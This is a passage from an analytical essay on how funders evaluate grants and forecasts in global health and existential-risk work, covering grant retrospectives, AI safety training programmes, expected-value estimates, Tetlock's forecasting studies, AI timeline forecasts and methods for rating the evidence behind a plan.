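GiveWell, which recommends charities working mostly on health in poor countries, found a similar pattern. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 that GiveWell's researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events they considered unlikely happened a little more often than predicted, and events they considered likely a little less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell also found that its staff and the charities were often too optimistic about timing. It gave no Brier score,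 so the resolution of its forecasts can't be compared with Open Philanthropy's.

GiveWell has since investigated what some of its grants achieved, which is more useful than checking milestones. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* describes four cases from a June 2026 webinar. In one, a $17 million grant to pay small sums to Nigerian parents who had their children vaccinated was about twice as cost-effective as expected. In another, a mosquito-net campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did about as well as expected.

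In the third case, GiveWell gave about $65 million in 2022 for dispensers that let households treat their water with chlorine. It estimated a 60% chance that the programme would reach its target of being six to eight times as cost-effective as handing out cash. Only about a third as many people used the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated. Routine monitoring by the charity running the programme had suggested much higher use, but a separate study and then independent surveys revealed the gap. GiveWell did not renew the funding.

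The fourth case is most like work on existential risk. GiveWell spent $13 million on advice to Tanzania's government about treating children with pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the right drug rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government was already working towards this, and GiveWell is less confident about how much the advice contributed. A plan that works by influencing officials is hard to evaluate, even for a funder that can send surveyors to clinics.

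### Twenty-three grants for the long-term future

Few outsiders have checked how a set of grants aimed at existential risk turned out. Sempere did so in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a 2021 review of a fund that supports work on AI risk and related subjects. At least two years after the fund made 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, Sempere searched online for their results. Eleven had done as well as expected or better, and six had fallen short. Sempere found too little information to judge the other six.

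The success rate depends heavily on those last six:

| Treatment of the six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Leave them out | 65% | 63% |
| Count them all as successes | 74% | 76% |

Sempere also left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest. Counting them as unknowns widens the range by number of grants to between 39% and 79%. Sempere summarized the success rate as 30 to 40%, but gave no calculation. When Sempere followed up on some of the unknown projects, several turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so projects with unknown outcomes did not necessarily fail.

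"Success" here means that a project did what the fund had hoped, which was often to produce an output. For instance, the fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this better than expected, but added that the videos' value depends on whether they lead people to become researchers or donors, which nobody had measured.

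The review was also quick, and Sempere later estimated in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that it contained two significant errors and about six minor ones. Still, applicants in the review who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do considerably better, so a track record may predict success better than a proposal does. Sempere could see those track records while judging the results, though, which could have influenced the ratings.

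### Training programmes without comparison groups

Much of the money for AI safety goes to programmes that prepare people for careers in the field. By mid-2026 they had received at least $70 million, according to Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator from outside the field, checked what 17 of them had published about their results:

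| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before the course began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to the main figure | 2 |

The programmes mostly publish the share of their graduates who work in AI safety, which is often high. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay's analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, gives a preliminary figure of around 80%. But people who apply are already interested in the subject, and many would have found such a job anyway. Employers might also have otherwise hired someone just as good.

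Suppose a programme has 100 graduates and 80 of them get jobs in the field. If 50 of the 80 would have got such jobs without it, the programme has brought in 30 people. If employers could have filled 20 of those 30 jobs equally well with other candidates, the field has gained only ten people. The programme could truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate whether the field had gained 30 people or ten.

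The best-documented programme is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. MATS asked one group what they might have done that winter instead, allowing more than one answer. Independent alignment research without a mentor was named by 24%, independent alignment research with a mentor by 13%, and a job at an ordinary technology company by 21%. In another survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without being paid. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that the programme may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them.

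Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, not to find people who would never have joined. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, said it would not exist without MATS. A large effect on a few people could justify the whole programme, but these are the participants' own guesses. In its analysis of a later survey with 123 respondents, MATS warns that the sample leans towards successful alumni and that their answers are "not a controlled estimate".

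Other evaluations have the same weakness. At ARENA, which teaches technical skills for AI safety, participants rated their confidence that they had chosen the right career at 7.7 out of 10 before the course and 8.4 after. ML4Good, another training programme, responded to Thomas-Walters by publishing its own assessment, which included costs and a response rate but no comparison group. It hopes to add one for its next course. Comparison groups should be fairly easy to find, since all 17 programmes reject most of their applicants, some only narrowly.

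Programmes also struggle to tell which applicants will do well. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026) compared earlier applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the people it admitted. In three groups of fellows, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated the fellows.

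These figures probably understate how well the applications identify good candidates, because mentors rated only the people who had been accepted. Similarly, height matters a great deal in choosing a professional basketball team, but it is a poor guide to who is best on the team because everyone on it is tall. Even so, applications are of little use in predicting who will stand out among good candidates. Thomas-Walters gives a similar example, in which a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior colleagues. The two who did best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

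### Can anyone estimate the risk removed?

Milestones and careers matter to these funders only as a way to lower the risk. The usual estimate of what a project is worth multiplies three numbers:

value of the project = value at stake × risk × fraction of the risk removed

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of destroying something worth 1,000 units, a project that removes a thousandth of that risk is worth 0.1 units. A funder can compare projects by dividing each one's value by its cost.

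In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, an online discussion, one contributor gives two examples of estimates in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of an AI catastrophe. If a campaign for a law on advanced AI has a 4% chance of success, and the law would lower the risk by one percentage point, the campaign is worth 400 microdooms. For research, the contributor supposes that 3,000 person-years have solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it would be half of what humanity needs. One person-year of average research is then worth about 1.7 microdooms (0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000).

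On these figures, the campaign is worth about 240 years of research. The contributor calls both estimates terrible but thinks they are better than nothing because they show where people disagree. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement. For example, the contributor reached the figure of 3,000 person-years by tripling a rough count of 1,000 that seemed low.

The contributor also mentions that a badly written law could raise the risk, perhaps by five percentage points. If a law that passes has a 10% chance of being that bad, the campaign's value falls from 400 microdooms to 160. At 20%, it falls to −80. The campaign does more harm than good on average once that chance exceeds one in six.

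In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a cost-effectiveness model that lets users set the probability that a project will have no effect and the probability that any effect will be harmful. The model then simulates many possible results. If a user thinks a project will most likely change nothing, the typical result is zero, and the average depends on the few simulations in which the project helps or harms. This range of results shows the uncertainty better than a single number, but the probabilities are still the user's guesses.

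The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a different part of the formula, the value at stake. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a world in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

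f × r × (v/r) = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, however high that risk was. When the risk is higher, there is more for the project to remove, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards, and these two effects cancel out.

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 20% and a project removes one ten-thousandth of it. Someone who assumes that survival would bring 10,000 more centuries will value the project at 0.2 centuries. But if the risk stays at 20% in every century, survival brings only five centuries on average, and the project is worth 0.0001 centuries, 2,000 times less.

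The main reply is that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century from next century on, surviving this century would again give humanity about 10,000 more centuries on average, and the higher estimate would be right. An astronomical value therefore requires pessimism about the present and great optimism about the future. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that the risk will fall so steeply and stay low.

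Thorstad makes another objection in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. Bostrom had argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving many millions of lives. But that calculation concerns the risk over humanity's whole future, perhaps a billion years. To have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, so a reduction that sounds trivial would be very hard to achieve. Thorstad adds that such calculations often assume an enormous future population, although birth rates are falling in much of the world.

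These objections matter most when a funder is deciding between existential risk and, say, malaria, and less when the choice is between two plans to prevent extinction this century, because the value at stake is the same for both plans. The choice between the plans depends on how much risk each one removes for the money, which nobody can measure.

In the 2021 review that mentions the earlier mistakes, Sempere tried to estimate the value of whole organisations' work but stopped before producing numbers. Finishing would have required resolving many uncertainties about each organisation and converting work as different as congressional testimony and research on emergency food into one unit. Some organisations measured only part of what they did. The careers charity 80,000 Hours counted changes in people's careers, but its own review suggested that these captured a minority of its value. For CSET,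 a Washington think tank, Sempere relied partly on Open Philanthropy's continued funding as evidence. That is reasonable when information is scarce, but it means the outside evaluation was partly based on the funder's own opinion.

One organisation, ALLFED, did have a numerical model. It studies how to feed people after a disaster that blocks out the sun, such as a nuclear war. Its model gave a 95% chance that extra money for this work would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere ran the model with different assumptions and got about 50%. ALLFED's estimate came from people who believed in the work, and a funder who picks the highest of many such estimates will also tend to pick one that is too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Still, the model showed exactly where ALLFED and Sempere disagreed, and the case for the work remained fairly strong under a sceptic's assumptions.

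### Betting on a few large successes

Funders who can't reliably pick winners can still aim for rare, large successes, an approach that Karnofsky called hits-based giving in a 2016 essay. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* applies the idea to AI risk. The fund compares itself to a start-up investor because governments may ignore an obscure policy proposal, but the effect could be very large if one adopts it.

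A funder who can barely tell good projects from bad ones in advance may do better by making many small grants, and then giving more to the projects that start to do well, than by trying to back only the good ones, provided that the failures are harmless. Counting successes, as in the review of the 23 grants, can also be misleading, because one grant might have been worth more than the other 22 combined.

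MATS is the standard example in AI safety. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) quotes the head of Coefficient Giving on its first grant to MATS, $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a side project run by some students. The first course had five fellows. MATS now takes about 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Whether MATS was a hit depends on what its alumni would otherwise have done, which the published surveys can't establish.

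Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish, and admits that this amounts to "trust me bro". There may be good reasons for secrecy, particularly in government work. But the case for hits-based giving depends mostly on how large the successes are, which outsiders can't check if the successes stay secret.

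People can also use this approach to excuse almost any record. Sempere was disappointed by a success rate of 30 to 40%, but added that it might show the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Someone could have called the fund too cautious if nearly all its grants had worked, or admirably bold if nearly all had failed. A funder can avoid this by saying in advance what would count as a hit, how many hits it expects and by when.

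Start-up investors can partly solve this problem by watching a company's revenue and users. Sempere suggests that funders could similarly support many new organisations for about two years and then drop most of them, but notes that existential-risk work has no equally reliable early signs of success.

### Who checks the funders?

No independent organisation does for existential risk what GiveWell does for global health. This is partly because GiveWell mainly serves many small donors, while a handful of large funders provide most of the money for existential risk and do their own research. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but has never published the results.

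Contributors to the online discussion about a charity evaluator suggest other reasons why public evaluations are scarce. They say the people best qualified to evaluate projects would rather make grants or work on the problems directly, and many of them know each other and avoid harsh public criticism. These people also disagree so much about AI that any ranking would reflect the evaluator's own view of the danger, and the field changes so fast that a review soon goes out of date. One contributor published long annual reviews of AI safety organisations for years, but found the work painful and was never sure how many people it helped. Sempere kept most of the grant-by-grant review private, partly because a mistaken judgement could hurt someone's career.

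Evaluation is still possible. A biosecurity researcher in the same discussion objected that early steps often give clear feedback. The researcher's team hopes to spot new pandemics by reading genetic material in samples, and it can test whether its method detects known viruses. Another contributor answered that such a test doesn't show how much an early warning would lower the risk of extinction. Both are right, and checking only the early steps would still catch many projects that weren't working. Kidd would like to see a "GiveWell for AI safety" and says he would fund one if MATS did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

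Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Two months later, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2026) expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI work that year. A new recruit would probably be responsible for more than $30 million in the first year. At the old rate of about one forecast for every $1 million, $1 billion in grants would produce about 1,000 new forecasts a year, compared with the 743 in total that staff had marked true or false by March 2022.

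More money per grantmaker can mean less scrutiny of each grant. Hazell commented in June that, as far as he could tell, investigations across the field were becoming less rigorous than a year before. The blogger Zvi (2025), who helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that a shortage of grantmakers could instead leave much of the new money unspent for years. 80,000 Hours discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

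Coefficient Giving has responded by trying to hire more staff and doing more "active grantmaking", in which it identifies a gap, designs an organisation to fill it and recruits a founder. Muehlhauser reports strong success with active grantmaking so far. Aaron Scher replied that he had seen no evidence to justify such confidence and that job applicants should ask for some. Another reader wanted a public account of what went wrong with the OpenAI grant.

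The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives part-time advisers a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for the fund, asked whether such quick judgements are good enough. If they are, Coefficient Giving could presumably spend its money the same way, and if they aren't, the fund may be doing harm. Muehlhauser answered that his staff spend much of their time developing strategy and starting new organisations, and that he sometimes has private information that makes him doubt a group the fund supports. Neither funder has published a comparison of how its grants turned out, so donors can't tell whether Coefficient Giving's extra months of investigation lead to better choices.

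## How accurate are the forecasts on which the plans rest?

A team can carry out its project as intended and still achieve little because it was wrong about the world. Any plan against existential risk assumes something about when the danger will arrive, who will control the technology and what governments will do. MacArthur chose its 2025 deadline partly by guessing who might be president after 2020. Open Philanthropy would have gained much less influence over AI from its grant to OpenAI if OpenAI had fallen behind.

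Suppose a foundation pays for a ten-year programme that takes on 50 people a year and trains them for two years as AI safety researchers, who then work on the problem until dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives after ten years, the programme will have supplied 1,800 person-years of research. If it arrives after eight, the total will be more than 40% lower. If it arrives after three, only the first group will have done any research, and the total will be 50 person-years, 97% less than in the ten-year case. The foundation could then save money by closing the programme early, but each group it had paid for would have contributed about 17 person-years on average instead of 180.

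### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to judge the accuracy of long-range forecasts by checking how past forecasts of ten years or more had turned out. He found a few studies, commissioned another, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from these studies.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Others are easier to check. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. Both look fairly good, but it is hard to say how good without knowing how much error the forecasters expected.

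Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Few studies allow a comparison with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, so a good record may only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the people who ran the most prominent forecasting exercises never checked how accurate their forecasts were.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

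Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics to predict events, then compared their answers with what happened. WNYC's *The Guessing Game* gives totals of 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives about 28,000 predictions. The larger total probably includes the probability of each possible answer as a separate prediction, since a typical question had three, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election.

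The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every answer an equal chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule predicting that recent trends would continue. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that statistical models did far better than the experts, and a group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse. Experts were more confident in their own field than outside it, but no more accurate.

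The experts' accuracy did vary with their style of thinking. Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big theory hedgehogs, and those who combine many smaller ideas foxes. Foxes had better calibration and resolution. They also learned more from surprises, changing their opinions by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If new evidence should have moved someone from 20% to 60%, the typical fox would have reached about 44% and the typical hedgehog about 28%. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists fox-like thinking and strong knowledge of the subject among the traits that correlated with accuracy in Tetlock's tournaments.

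The hedgehogs' average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average fox forecast, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. An organisation whose staff all share one theory of how disaster will come can't rely on this, since their errors will tend to be in the same direction.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, which experts would have got right, and offered fixed choices, which kept random guessers from giving absurd answers. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks experts know nothing, but it doesn't explain why experts did worse than a simple rule.

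*Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) discusses another defence of hedgehogs, that they are good at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy would grow if the government spent heavily. This matters a great deal for safety plans because a theory of change consists largely of conditional forecasts. But these forecasts are especially hard to score. If the biosecurity group never publishes its paper, nobody will learn whether companies would have adopted the method.

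### What experts could see 25 years ahead

A few of Tetlock's questions were about events much further ahead and could be scored by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 forecasters also predicted which borders would change.

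The table combines their results with figures from a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024). The ranking score is roughly the chance that a case where change happened had received a higher probability than one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Subject | Forecasters | Average Brier score | Ranking score, 5 years ahead | Ranking score, 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
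| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | About 0.86 | About 0.75 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | About 0.86 | About 0.75 |

Even 25 years ahead, specialists on nuclear weapons could identify which countries were likely to get them. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance, while other forecasters gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists on borders were no better than other forecasters at predicting border changes. The commentator Daniel Treisman suggests this is because building a bomb requires a few well-understood conditions, whereas borders change for many different reasons. If he is right, planners may be better at forecasting which countries could build a dangerous technology than at forecasting whether those countries will agree to control it.

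This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only 47 people took part, 15 of them nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming one. Tetlock and colleagues say that the specialists' advantage would have quickly disappeared if a nuclear-armed Iran had led to further proliferation in the region. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Most estimates of extinction risk fall between zero and 10%, a range in which these forecasters could not give an answer.

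### A tournament about human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked directly about catastrophe. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed groups, and typically spent dozens of hours in total. Because a correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, the organisers also offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' answers.

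| Forecast for 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |

The AI figures come from a separate post by the Forecasting Research Institute and cover experts on AI.

In a forecasting study by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), four months of debate barely changed either side's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when being wrong is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

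Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* offered more ordinary explanations, saying that they had to argue in written comments, often waited over a week for a reply, and lost interest. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The two groups differed in more than expertise, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meeting.

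The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than who answers it. In the institute's survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "one in a thousand", than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody knows how much less.

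Forecasters can disagree enough to reverse a funder's priorities. The median superforecaster thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that engineered pathogens pose about 30 times as much existential risk as nuclear war over the next century. Ord's figures include disasters short of extinction, but that probably does not explain the whole difference.

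### How the near-term questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

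Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI results, experts had given what happened an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on carbon capture, perhaps because they expected faster change in both.

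### AI moved faster than most people expected

Forecasts about AI have continued to be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in October. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

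| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
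| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

These misses are partly related. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Anyone who expected progress to slow to its earlier rate would have been wrong about several of these questions for the same reason.

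Some AI forecasts have been accurate. Six years after a survey of 352 AI scientists, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall expectations about right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median one-year forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skill by 20 points. Todd notes that most people correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

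These AI forecasts underestimated progress, whereas the records of late theses and expensive bridges support the usual suspicion that failed plans were too optimistic. A foundation that chose the ten-year training programme in 2024 because it thought predictions of rapid progress far-fetched would have run a serious risk of finishing too late. Underestimating AI can also make a plan too modest. A safety team that expected no help from AI with difficult mathematics until the 2050s might have rejected an approach that has since become practical.

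### A forecast that moved in both directions

Making every forecast date earlier would be a mistake, because forecasts have shifted in both directions. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI overtakes humans in 2027. At the end of 2025 it made its dates about three years later and put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

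In August the group hardly changed its dates. It had improved its model and felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

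The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The group calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in its most aggressive forecast in August, it had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

The speed-up is a reason to doubt the model, which gave it a 4% chance, though events that unlikely do sometimes happen. Suppose the group had thought there was a 10% chance that its model was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of this speed-up if it was. Seeing the speed-up should then have raised the 10% to 58%. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Its new dates come partly from simple extrapolations and partly from the old model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate.

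That estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Does near-term accuracy help with catastrophe?

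In the persuasion tournament, accurate short-range forecasters did not agree about catastrophe, so funders could not use short-range accuracy to decide whose estimates to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. A modest relationship could have gone undetected, because there were few questions and the participants were a select group. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

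Asking many more questions might not settle the argument, because the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed about the near future. Suppose the worried group gives a milestone a 30% chance and the unworried group gives it 25%. If the milestone is reached, someone undecided between the groups should raise their confidence in the worried group only from 50% to about 55%.

The four AI results separated the tournament's experts from its superforecasters more clearly. If the results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflected the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are much weaker evidence than that. They support the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but not necessarily their view of how dangerous it would be. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking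 More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that the transformation of society many of them also predicted has yet to appear.

### Plans that work in several futures

Planners who distrust their forecasts can look for a plan that works reasonably well whichever forecast is right. Zvi criticises plans that need more time than 2027 may allow, but also plans that assume everything will happen in 2027 and have no fallback. Suppose a foundation can choose between three plans, and their value depends on when dangerous AI arrives:

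| Plan | Value if it arrives in three years | Value if it arrives in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency work now | 10 | 2 |
| Long training programme | 1 | 12 |
| Flexible plan | 6 | 8 |

The flexible plan is never more than four units worse than the best choice, while the other two could be nine or ten units worse. This is a good reason to choose it if nobody trusts the probabilities. But it has the highest average value only if the chance of a three-year arrival is between about 44% and 60%. Below that range the training programme is better, and above it the emergency work is better. The foundation therefore still needs a forecast, although a rough one may be enough.

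A flexible plan can also fail in a future that nobody considered. Listing more futures might reduce that risk, but it can make forecasts worse. When Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, their probabilities added up to 100%. After he divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas. Scaling the probabilities back to 100% did not restore the lost accuracy, and the foxes ended up no more accurate than the "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea.

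Some measures depend less on accurate dates. Screening DNA orders, for example, would make an attack harder whether AI that can design viruses arrives in 2027 or 2037, as long as attackers still have to order DNA from a company.

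## What tests could tell a sound strategy from an unsupported one?

No test can show in advance that a plan will lower existential risk, but good tests can reveal that one of its steps won't work or would have happened anyway. For example, before it spends any of its grant, the biosecurity group could investigate whether an attacker would have to order DNA from a company. Some tests take a few days and others take years. Organisations that work on existential risk have used very few of them, at least in public.

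### Rating the evidence for each link

The easiest test is to write down what each step needs and how good the evidence for it is. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025), a guide from Durham University, recommends giving each step its own page with eight columns, one for each kind of fact that matters. The table applies these categories to the step of the DNA plan in which a trade association endorses the screening method and companies then start to use it.

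| What has to be true | In the DNA example |
|---|---|
| The cause occurs | The association endorses the method |
| The effect occurs | Companies screen their orders |
| Nothing else explains the effect | No new law already obliges them to screen |
| The timing and size fit | Companies start soon after the endorsement, not before it |
| Supporting conditions are in place | Companies have staff who can deal with the alarms |
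| Obstacles are absent or guarded against | Rivals that skip screening don't take the customers |
| The cause works in the expected way | Large customers ask suppliers whether they follow the association's advice |
| The setting allows it | Competition law lets companies agree on a common practice |

Some of these facts matter more than others. Good evidence that companies lack the staff would seriously weaken the case for the plan, but evidence that competition law allows the agreement would barely support it, since many legal agreements are never made. Some of the evidence won't exist until after the event.

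What an assessor should check depends on how each step in a plan is supposed to work. Cartwright and colleagues use the example of a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. A higher price might cut sales because people mind paying more, or because it reminds them of the government's health warnings. The reminder works only if shoppers connect the higher price with the tax and remember the warnings. A plan that says only that the tax will cut sales omits the detail needed to test it.

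Each piece of evidence also needs to be checked for truth and relevance. If 30 companies told the biosecurity group in a survey that they would adopt its method, the count might be accurate, but a manager's survey answer is a weak guide to what the company will pay for.

A plan fails this test if there is good evidence against a step it needs. Cartwright and colleagues say that a theory of change can be no stronger than its weakest link. It may be weaker, because the chances of the separate links multiply. They also warn that a lack of evidence is not evidence against a step. Where evidence is missing, the team knows what to investigate next. Cartwright and colleagues rate evidence in words such as "weak" and "strong", because planners seldom have good grounds for exact probabilities.

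The rating probably takes days or weeks of staff time, and somebody outside the team should do it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) contains the closest thing to this in work on existential risk, a questionnaire for AI researchers, with answers for five papers as examples. Researchers explain how their own work is meant to lower the risk and how it could hasten the danger, but nobody rates the evidence behind their answers.

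### Asking opponents what would change their minds

A team that believes in its plan is unlikely to look hard for evidence against it. One remedy is to ask well-informed critics what finding, obtainable within a few years, would persuade them that the plan is sound, and to ask the team what finding would make it abandon the plan. A team's failure to name such a finding counts against its plan, and counts less than if the team names one that is later observed.

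The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. The two groups looked for the questions whose answers should change their views the most, most of which would be resolved by 2030.

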